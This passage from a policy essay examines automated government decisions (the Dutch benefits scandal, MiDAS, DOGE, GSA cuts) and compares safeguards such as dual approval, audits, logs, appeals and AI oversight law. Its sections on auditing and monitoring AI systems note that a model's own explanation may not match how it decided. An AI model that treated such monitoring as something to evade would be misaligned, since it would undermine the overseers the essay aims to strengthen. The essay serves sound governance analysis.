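Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly labelled around 40,000 parents as fraudsters and made them repay their childcare benefits, according to NL Times. The harshest rule came from the tax office's reading of the law and, unlike in Australia, had little to do with software. Under this rule, a parent who couldn't document a small part of her childcare costs lost her right to the whole benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €100 might owe the full €10,000.

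Many people had a chance to object. Parliament had passed the law, and parents could appeal to judges, but the country's highest administrative court supported the strict reading until October 2019, so appeals seldom helped. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, urged compensation in 2017, but her superiors ignored her. In December 2024 she became the junior minister in charge of compensating the parents, as DutchNews.nl's *Former civil servant takes over child benefit scandal portfolio* (2024) reported.

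Software mostly influenced whom the tax office suspected. From 2013, a model that learned from past cases scored applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications, but the system didn't show them why a score was high. NL Times' *Over 68,000 people come forward as victims of benefits scandal* describes their scrutiny as often inadequate. The model was closer to modern AI than Robodebt was, but the scandal had begun years before the model existed.

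Correction has been slow and inaccurate. NL Times put the expected cost at €11.7 billion and reported that the last victims would probably have to wait until 2027. In January 2025, a committee warned that compensation could take 20 years unless the government intervened. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that officials believed parents who said they had received no letters because the officials assumed their own records of letters were incomplete. If each of those 20,000 parents received the standard €30,000, the mistake cost €600 million.

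Over 1,600 children of affected parents were living away from home because social workers had removed them, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Social workers might have removed some of these children even without the scandal. Where the scandal did cause a removal, compensation years later can't restore the time the child and family spent apart.

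### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013, at about the time it cut roughly a third of its staff. MiDAS searched for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records, sent claimants a questionnaire, and could find them guilty of fraud if they didn't answer within ten days. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole period when they had worked for only part of it. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000.

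Agency managers and their contractors set these rules. Claimants could appeal, but many had stopped using the online accounts where the agency sent its notices. Some found out only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, after about two years. When it reviewed some 22,000 of them, it withdrew about 93%. A human reviewer could have found the high failure rate within weeks by checking a hundred random cases. Refunds took until 2017, and victims had to go to the state's supreme court to establish that they could claim damages. By the time a judge approved a $20 million settlement in 2024, some victims had gone bankrupt or lost their homes.

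### DOGE's access across agencies

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to replace the government's digital service. He ordered agencies to set up DOGE teams of at least four people, typically including an engineer, a lawyer and a personnel specialist, and to give DOGE access to all their unclassified records and computer systems. Elon Musk led the effort informally until May. DOGE had only around a hundred staff, who worked inside dozens of agencies at once.

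These teams examined the Treasury's payment systems, helped close the foreign aid agency USAID, and pushed agencies to cancel contracts and dismiss staff. At the Social Security Administration, they gained access to the records of nearly everyone in the country. In April 2025, news organisations reported that the agency had moved more than 6,000 living immigrants to its list of dead people to pressure them to leave. Without a valid Social Security number, a person can hardly work legally or keep a bank account. Moving them to the list required only the power to edit a database that banks and employers rely on, and could be done without AI.

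DOGE used AI to choose what to cut. In June 2025, the news organisation ProPublica described a tool that a DOGE engineer had written to find dispensable contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool gave a language model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model sometimes valued a contract worth about $35,000 at $34 million. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, so one engineer had in effect chosen which contracts a department with over 400,000 employees would consider cancelling. Staff reviewed the list before cancelling any, and ProPublica confirmed about two dozen cancellations.

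According to Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, DOGE wanted to use a second, more ambitious tool, the "AI Deregulation Decision Tool," to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Under American law, an agency must generally invite public comments before repealing a rule and give reasons that a court can examine, so proposing a repeal is much easier than completing one. The tool therefore saves the most work in proposing repeals, which is the stage with the fewest outside checks.

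### Presidential power and AI power

Without the president's backing, nobody would have needed to read the list made by the engineer at Veterans Affairs. The president, however, could have closed USAID, ordered staff cuts and opened the databases without any AI. He needed only short emails to dismiss about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies.

Most of the power therefore came from the presidency, and much of the rest from ordinary computer systems that agencies had built over decades. AI mainly let small teams decide faster what to cut. It may also have made the cuts easier to defend, because a leader who says software will take over the work doesn't have to explain who else will do it.

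Courts stopped some of these actions, but often only temporarily. In March 2025 a judge blocked DOGE's access to Social Security records, but the Supreme Court allowed that access again in June. Another judge found that closing USAID probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later.

Even a final ruling could come too late. In September 2025, a judge decided that the government's personnel office had unlawfully ordered the dismissal of thousands of recently hired employees. He did not order the government to rehire them, partly because many had found other jobs. The same month, another judge ruled that the president had unlawfully dismissed the inspectors general. She didn't reinstate them either, because the president could have dismissed them again after giving Congress the required notice.

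Some mistakes were easy to reverse. In February 2025, the agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal dismissed a few hundred people and withdrew nearly all the dismissals within days, although it had trouble reaching some of them because it had shut off their email. The damage at USAID was harder to reverse. Researchers had to abandon clinical trials the agency was funding while volunteers were still taking experimental drugs, and a new aid agency can't complete those trials. A court order also can't make people forget personal data they have already seen.

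By November 2025, DOGE no longer existed as a central body, according to the head of the personnel office. Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* reports that people DOGE hired have kept working on automation in several agencies.

### Automation at the General Services Administration

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings, contracts and technology for other agencies, was one of DOGE's main bases. It has lost nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024, according to Savage Minds. Government Executive (2025) reported that at least 2,100 employees accepted an offer to resign with several months' pay, and that GSA closed 18F, a team that helped other agencies with software. So GSA lost people who could have checked automated systems just as it began introducing more of them.

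In April 2026, GSA was aiming to save a million hours of work through automation and simpler procedures, according to Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026). By June it claimed to have saved about 900,000, which FedManager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use* breaks down into 400,000 from automation and 500,000 from improvements that employees suggested. The agency also says 70% of its staff now use AI regularly, up from 15% at the start of Trump's second term.

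These time savings are small compared with the staff cuts. If a full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, the 2,100 people who resigned had worked about 3.8 million hours a year. Even if GSA saves the 400,000 automated hours every year, that would replace only about a tenth of their work. The savings figures also come from GSA itself, and most of the automated work seems to have been repetitive tasks rather than decisions. The figures show that GSA has automated some work, but they are not evidence that AI made the cuts possible.

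The General Services Administration (GSA) has already had to reverse some of its staff cuts. A federal watchdog found that it had made cuts without analysing which skills it needed, according to Government Executive's *Severe staffing cuts at GSA are harming agencies across government, watchdog says* (2026). About half of the staff who managed public buildings had left, and other agencies delayed projects or no longer knew whom to call. Federal News Network's *After DOGE-era cuts, GSA resumes hiring, scrutinizes in-office attendance for employees* (2026) reported in April that GSA was trying to hire hundreds of people.

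### Comparing the cases

| Case | Number of deciders | Reversible harm | Irreversible harm | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A few officials wrote the rule; a Cabinet committee approved it | Debts and payments | Deaths, illness, years of distress | Over 4 years to stop; payments into 2028 |
| Dutch scandal | Hundreds, including parliament, tax officials and judges | Debts and fraud labels | Years that families spent apart | About 14 years to stop; compensation until at least 2027 |
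| MiDAS | Agency managers and contractors, probably a few dozen | Fraud findings and penalties | Lost homes, some bankruptcies | About 2 years to stop; last settlement in 2024 |
| US cuts since 2025 | The president, agency heads and about 100 DOGE staff | Some dismissals and contracts | Abandoned trials, exposed data, lost expertise | Days for some dismissals; never for others |

The Dutch case had the most decision-makers and lasted the longest. Having more people involved didn't protect parents, because the judges accepted the tax office's reading of the law and so added little independent judgement. The case also shows that a government can do this kind of harm without concentrating power among a few officials. Robodebt and MiDAS are better evidence of what automation adds, since in both cases officials used software to accuse far more people than their staff could have investigated.

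We can't estimate how common such failures are from these four cases, because they became famous for going badly. A welfare agency that notices an error in its software and fixes it within a week rarely attracts a public inquiry.

### The same tools for other ends

Schneier and Sanders conclude in an essay on the blog Schneier on Security that DOGE's use of AI had more to do with consolidating power than with helping the public, but they blame the aims of the people in charge rather than the technology. Another administration could have used AI to translate government services for people who speak little English, or to do a first check of the documents in disability claims. About 30,000 Americans die each year waiting for a decision on such a claim.

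Estonia's government delivers some benefits, such as support for new parents, often without anyone applying, according to Savage Minds. Much of this is ordinary matching of official records, as in Robodebt, but an Estonian parent who does nothing may still get the benefit, whereas an Australian could end up with a debt by not responding. Estonia's approach widens access but doesn't spread power, because an office that can start payments to every family automatically could also stop them.

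AI is more likely to spread power when people outside the government control it. In 2024 the Californian news organisation CalMatters launched Digital Democracy, a website that combines transcripts of legislative hearings with records of votes and donations. AI helps transcribe the hearings, which are too numerous for a few journalists to watch themselves. CalMatters reporters used the data to show that legislators often let bills die by not voting, which let them avoid going on record against a bill.

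## Which safeguards keep power divided and errors correctable?

CalMatters can tell voters which bills died without a vote, but only a check can stop a bad bill from passing. An institution can also reduce the harm from bad decisions by making them easier to undo or finding out about them sooner. Most proposed safeguards do one of these things.

### More independent checks

Requiring two people to approve an act prevents either from doing it alone. For this reason, American missile officers have worked in pairs for decades. The rule doesn't restrain the president, whose launch order they carry out, and each use takes up a second person's time.

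A second approval adds little when the second person goes along with the first. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses in an Australian children's hospital, where many drugs required a check by two nurses. The two nurses worked independently in only about 1% of these checks. In over 90%, the first nurse had already told the second something that could influence her. The required checks were not clearly linked to fewer errors. In the benefits agency, both reviewers should therefore read the household's documents and write down an answer before they see each other's or the software's.

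It also matters who the second person is. The director and the operations official already meet a two-person requirement, but his signature does little to limit the director's power if she can dismiss him for withholding it.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic governance, military operations and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on how reversible the decisions are and on what makes them legitimate. A required share of humans would not limit the power of the director or the official, because both are human. To do that, the rule would have to require a specific number of people, forbid any of them to dismiss another, and count only those who see the evidence and can refuse.

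The law behind the Silicon Valley Bank guarantee comes close to a participation rule, and the government still acted within a weekend. Such a rule doesn't have to be slow if the participants are ready, but we can't tell from one success how often these rules prevent mistakes.

Overseers may also need AI systems of their own. If a parliamentary committee relies on summaries from the agency's tool, the operations official influences what the committee learns. The US Congress had a similar problem with presidents' budget figures, and in 1974 it created the Congressional Budget Office to make its own estimates. A separate AI system could help a committee compare thousands of benefit decisions with the statute. The committee would need staff who can question the results and direct access to the agency's records, because otherwise it would only be analysing what the agency chose to send. There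 is little evidence yet on whether legislatures with their own AI stop more bad decisions.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) recommends that public bodies buy AI from several suppliers and require common interfaces and portable data, so that an agency can replace one model without rebuilding its systems. It also suggests giving several models the same cases and comparing their answers.

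Suppose two models each get 2,000 of the agency's 100,000 files wrong, and 1,000 of these mistakes are the same. Caseworkers can find half of each model's mistakes by reading only the 2,000 files on which the models disagree, but they will miss the 1,000 shared mistakes. The agency also has to pay for and secure two systems.

Having several suppliers protects an institution from depending on one company, but also makes a company that refuses an order easier to replace. Companies that refuse US government orders already face a greater risk of losing contracts. In June 2026, President Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, it directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A government with several interchangeable suppliers can do this with little disruption,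 so buying from several suppliers is a poor substitute for checks inside the institution.

### Decisions that are easier to undo

A staged rollout limits how many people a mistake can affect, but only if each stage lasts longer than the harm takes to appear. Suppose the agency adds a region every two weeks, and the first evictions come 13 weeks after a wrong cut. By then, seven of the ten regions are using the software. Slower stages also delay the benefits if the software is good.

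Someone must also be willing to stop a rollout when its trials go badly. During the 2015 Robodebt trials, most recipients never contacted the department. This was a clear warning about the design, but the department expanded the scheme anyway. A better plan would state in advance which results would end the rollout and give someone outside the project the authority to end it.

An expiry date makes a decision lapse unless somebody renews it. Supporters then have to win agreement again to keep it, and opponents don't have to assemble a majority to repeal it. The US Congress extended some surveillance powers in the Patriot Act several times, but let three lapse in March 2020. Expiry dates take up legislators' time and make it harder for people to plan. They also fail when the person who benefits controls the renewal, as Hitler did when the Enabling Act came up for renewal in 1937.

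A waiting period between a decision and its effect gives courts, journalists and affected people time to respond. It's most useful when the harm is permanent and someone outside can still intervene. But a leader may declare an emergency or ignore the period, as Trump did when he dismissed the inspectors general. Software could enforce the delay more reliably, for example by preventing officials from stopping any payment until 60 days after a notice, provided the director can't change this setting alone.

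An organisation can abandon an automated system if it has kept staff who can take over. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires expertise, institutional knowledge and working procedures for deciding together. If the benefits agency kept 80 of its 400 caseworkers, employing them at £40,000 each would cost £3.2 million a year. At the old rate, they could handle the 20,000 most urgent households, a fifth of the total, while the agency hired more caseworkers.

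Keeping staff as a safeguard only works if they keep practising. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. After long reliance on automation, the pilots could still handle the controls well but had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Caseworkers may similarly remember how to fill in the forms but forget how to judge an unusual family's situation. Their agency could give them a random share of real files every month without the software's answer, which would also let it compare their decisions with the software's.

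### Feedback that reaches someone who can act

Outside auditors need records of how an automated system reached its decisions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want these records to include the inputs, the versions of the model and its instructions, the sources the system retrieved and the uncertainty of its outputs. Auditors could then search across many cases and find, for example, that an agency's refusals doubled the day somebody changed one line of the instructions.

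An auditor can change one fact in a file, such as the claimant's postcode, and check whether the model's decision changes. This is stronger evidence of how the model decides than its own explanation, which may not match how it reached the answer.

Some institutions already require some of these safeguards. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance that took effect in September 2026. Pentagon software teams must record which models they used and have a person approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. Approved AI services must let designated authorities audit and monitor their use. But the Pentagon designates those authorities, so outsiders cannot open these records.

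Logs cost money to store and contain private information. They also help only if somebody reads them, as Knight Capital's 97 unread emails showed. If the operations official keeps the only copy, he may be able to delete the entries about himself, so the auditor should receive a copy of each entry as the system writes it.

Random audits find mistakes in cases that nobody suspected, and the sample can be small. If an auditor checks 300 random decisions and finds none wrong, she can be about 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce a sample with no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Finding rare mistakes takes larger samples, but an auditor can spare innocent households unnecessary visits by reading the records first.

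Audits may also change behaviour. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares Brazilian municipalities that had been audited before with those that had not, and finds that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%. A lottery chose which municipalities to audit, so this is strong evidence that the audits caused the reduction. The result may not carry over to AI, because stealing public money is different from failing to notice a faulty model.

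Appeals let people who know their own circumstances correct the agency, but each appeal usually corrects only one case, as in Robodebt. Suppose 3,000 households wrongly lose money, 5% appeal, and all who appeal win. The agency corrects 150 mistakes and leaves 2,850. A stronger rule would require the agency to publish important rulings and to suspend a type of decision once, say, a fifth of the appeals against it succeed.

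The Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me* proposes that an identifiable official review every life-altering AI decision and give written reasons. It also recommends that federal agencies publish lists of the AI systems they use, with each system's criteria, known limitations and ways to appeal. Claimants can't challenge a system they don't know about, so the lists would make appeals more useful, though they would also add paperwork.

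Legal protection for staff who report wrongdoing helps when they know something that the records don't show. If protection raises each person's chance of exposing an unlawful order from one in 200 to one in 20, the chance that somebody in a group of 20 does so rises from about 10% to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If only the operations official were left, the chance would be 5% even with protection, so protection can't make up for losing the other staff who could have noticed the order.

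Financial rewards also seem to encourage employees to report fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds it studied in American health care and 14% of those in other industries. Health care whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, though other differences between industries may explain part of the gap. Reporting channels also attract mistaken and malicious complaints, and someone outside the director's control has to sort them.

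### What the law requires

Most current rules require a human somewhere in the process. Those that require more than one generally let a single organisation supply them all.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them safely, and stay aware of automation bias. A single overseer can meet these requirements. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that oversight also depends on that person's training and authority.

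The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This divides the decision only partly, because the Act's explanatory text, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The requirement also doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, and mistakes in those uses can deprive people of their freedom.

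These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the trade association Leaseurope, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside other products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the delayed stand-alone uses.

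The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) sets rules for how US civilian agencies use AI. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the Department of Homeland Security follows the memorandum in defining high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. The memorandum requires testing, human oversight and a way to appeal, which improves feedback, but it sets no minimum number of people who must agree.

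The Department of Homeland Security's AI policy, revised in September 2026, forbids staff to rely solely on AI for arrests or benefit denials. But it also lets one official, the chief AI officer, waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. The officer must consult relevant officials and document the reasons. Critics quoted in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* object that a waiver needs no independent review or notice to Congress, and never expires.

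Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires several senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. This review divides the decision about which weapons to have among several people, but it doesn't divide the decision to strike. The directive largely doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, such as Maven.

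The policy is changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisions AI initiating actions while humans monitor them. The Pentagon replied that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline for the update.

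A Senate committee's draft defence bill would set stricter rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would require records of how systems select targets and a repository of failures and near misses. It would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, though not using it in nuclear targeting. These measures would mostly improve feedback, and they would depend on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the government proposed to cut by two-thirds.

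### Measuring concentration

None of these laws requires an institution to report how many people control its decisions. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to track who belongs to their decisive coalitions over time, because each step towards automation can look harmless by itself. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model would affect human decision-making. Boudreaux suggests watching how much time people have to decide and how many tasks an AI system handles.

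Decision time is easy to record, and a sharp drop is hard to explain away. If caseworkers used to spend 20 minutes on a file and now approve one every 30 seconds, they are probably no longer checking the files. Coalition size, the smallest number of people who must agree to a decision, is more informative but easier to manipulate. A director could add ten signatures to a form and report a minimal coalition of 12, even if all ten signers work for her and never refuse. To detect this, outside auditors would have to interview staff and look for cases in which someone refused.

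*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues) proposes a broader measure. For each pair of actors, it would record the resources one has, how it influences the other, which actions it can affect and how strongly, and the burden that influencing or complying places on each side. Experts would choose the indicators through several rounds of anonymous surveys and interviews, partly so that powerful participants don't dominate the others.

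The index is still a concept without measurements. It compares large groups, such as governments, technology companies and civil society, so it might show almost no change in the government's power over claimants if two officials took over the work of 135 people. The framework would be more useful here if researchers applied it to the director and the claimants. It would then show that she could impose a cut much more easily than before, although claimants found it no easier to resist one.

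### The case against more checks

Checks take time, and sometimes a delay does more harm than a mistake. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that Hegseth, announcing a new command for autonomous warfare, said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". If a rival can strike within seconds, a commander who needs three signatures may lose before getting them all.

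The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints a Pentagon announcement that applies this argument to defences against drones. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk. They may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days. If an official doesn't decide within 30 days, the request goes to the secretary's office. These rules are sensible ways to reduce wasted time. But officials must justify every denial in writing, and if approvals need less explanation, it will be easier to approve a request than to deny it.

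The need for speed is a strong argument for fewer human checks when shooting down an approaching drone, but a weak one when choosing a building to bomb next week. Even against a drone, several people can approve the weapon's instructions in advance, including where it may fire and at what, so the military keeps a check on the most important decision without slowing its response to the attack.

More checks can also blur responsibility. When seven people sign a harmful rule, each can say that the other six approved it. One remedy is to make a single named official responsible for the decision and let the others only block it, giving their reasons in writing. Voters and courts then know whom to blame for a decision or for blocking one.

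A more general objection is that institutions will adapt without new safeguards, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that institutions may have years instead of decades to adapt this time, and that concentrated power weakens the groups that would demand a correction. Both sides are extrapolating from history. The reply is more convincing for irreversible decisions, because adapting later doesn't help people already ruined by the first mistake.

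### Matching the safeguards to the harm

The benefits agency's model flagged 5,000 households, of which 2,000 are overpaid and 3,000 are paid correctly. A letter asking for information is easy to correct, so one official can approve the whole batch. Stopping payments is harder to correct, because a household whose payment is wrongly stopped could be evicted before the agency repairs the mistake. In this example, we assume that happens to 5% of those households.

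The agency could first give two months' notice and keep paying during that time. If 40% of households reply and settle their cases, 1,800 correctly paid households remain at risk. Continuing the overpayments, at £50 a month per household, costs at most £200,000. A caseworker could then spend an hour, costing £30, on each household that hasn't replied. Suppose she recognises 80% of the correctly paid households and confirms every real overpayment. A second caseworker, equally accurate and fully independent, could check each household whose payments the first wants to stop.

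| Safeguards in place | Correctly paid households that lose payments | Expected evictions | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 150 | – |
| Two months' notice | 1,800 | 90 | £200,000 |
| Notice and one caseworker | 360 | 18 | £90,000 |
| Notice and two caseworkers | 72 | About 4 | £47,000 |

The second caseworker prevents about 14 evictions, at a cost of roughly £3,300 per eviction. A third would prevent about three more, at roughly £13,000 per eviction. Whether the third is worthwhile depends on how much harm an eviction does, but the agency can at least compare the cost with the number of evictions prevented.

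Having two people spend an hour on each of the original 5,000 letters would cost £300,000 and prevent very little lasting harm. The agency should spend that time on decisions to stop payments. One caseworker could approve a new emergency payment the same day and leave the check until later, because a mistake would cost the agency some money but wouldn't make a family lose its home.
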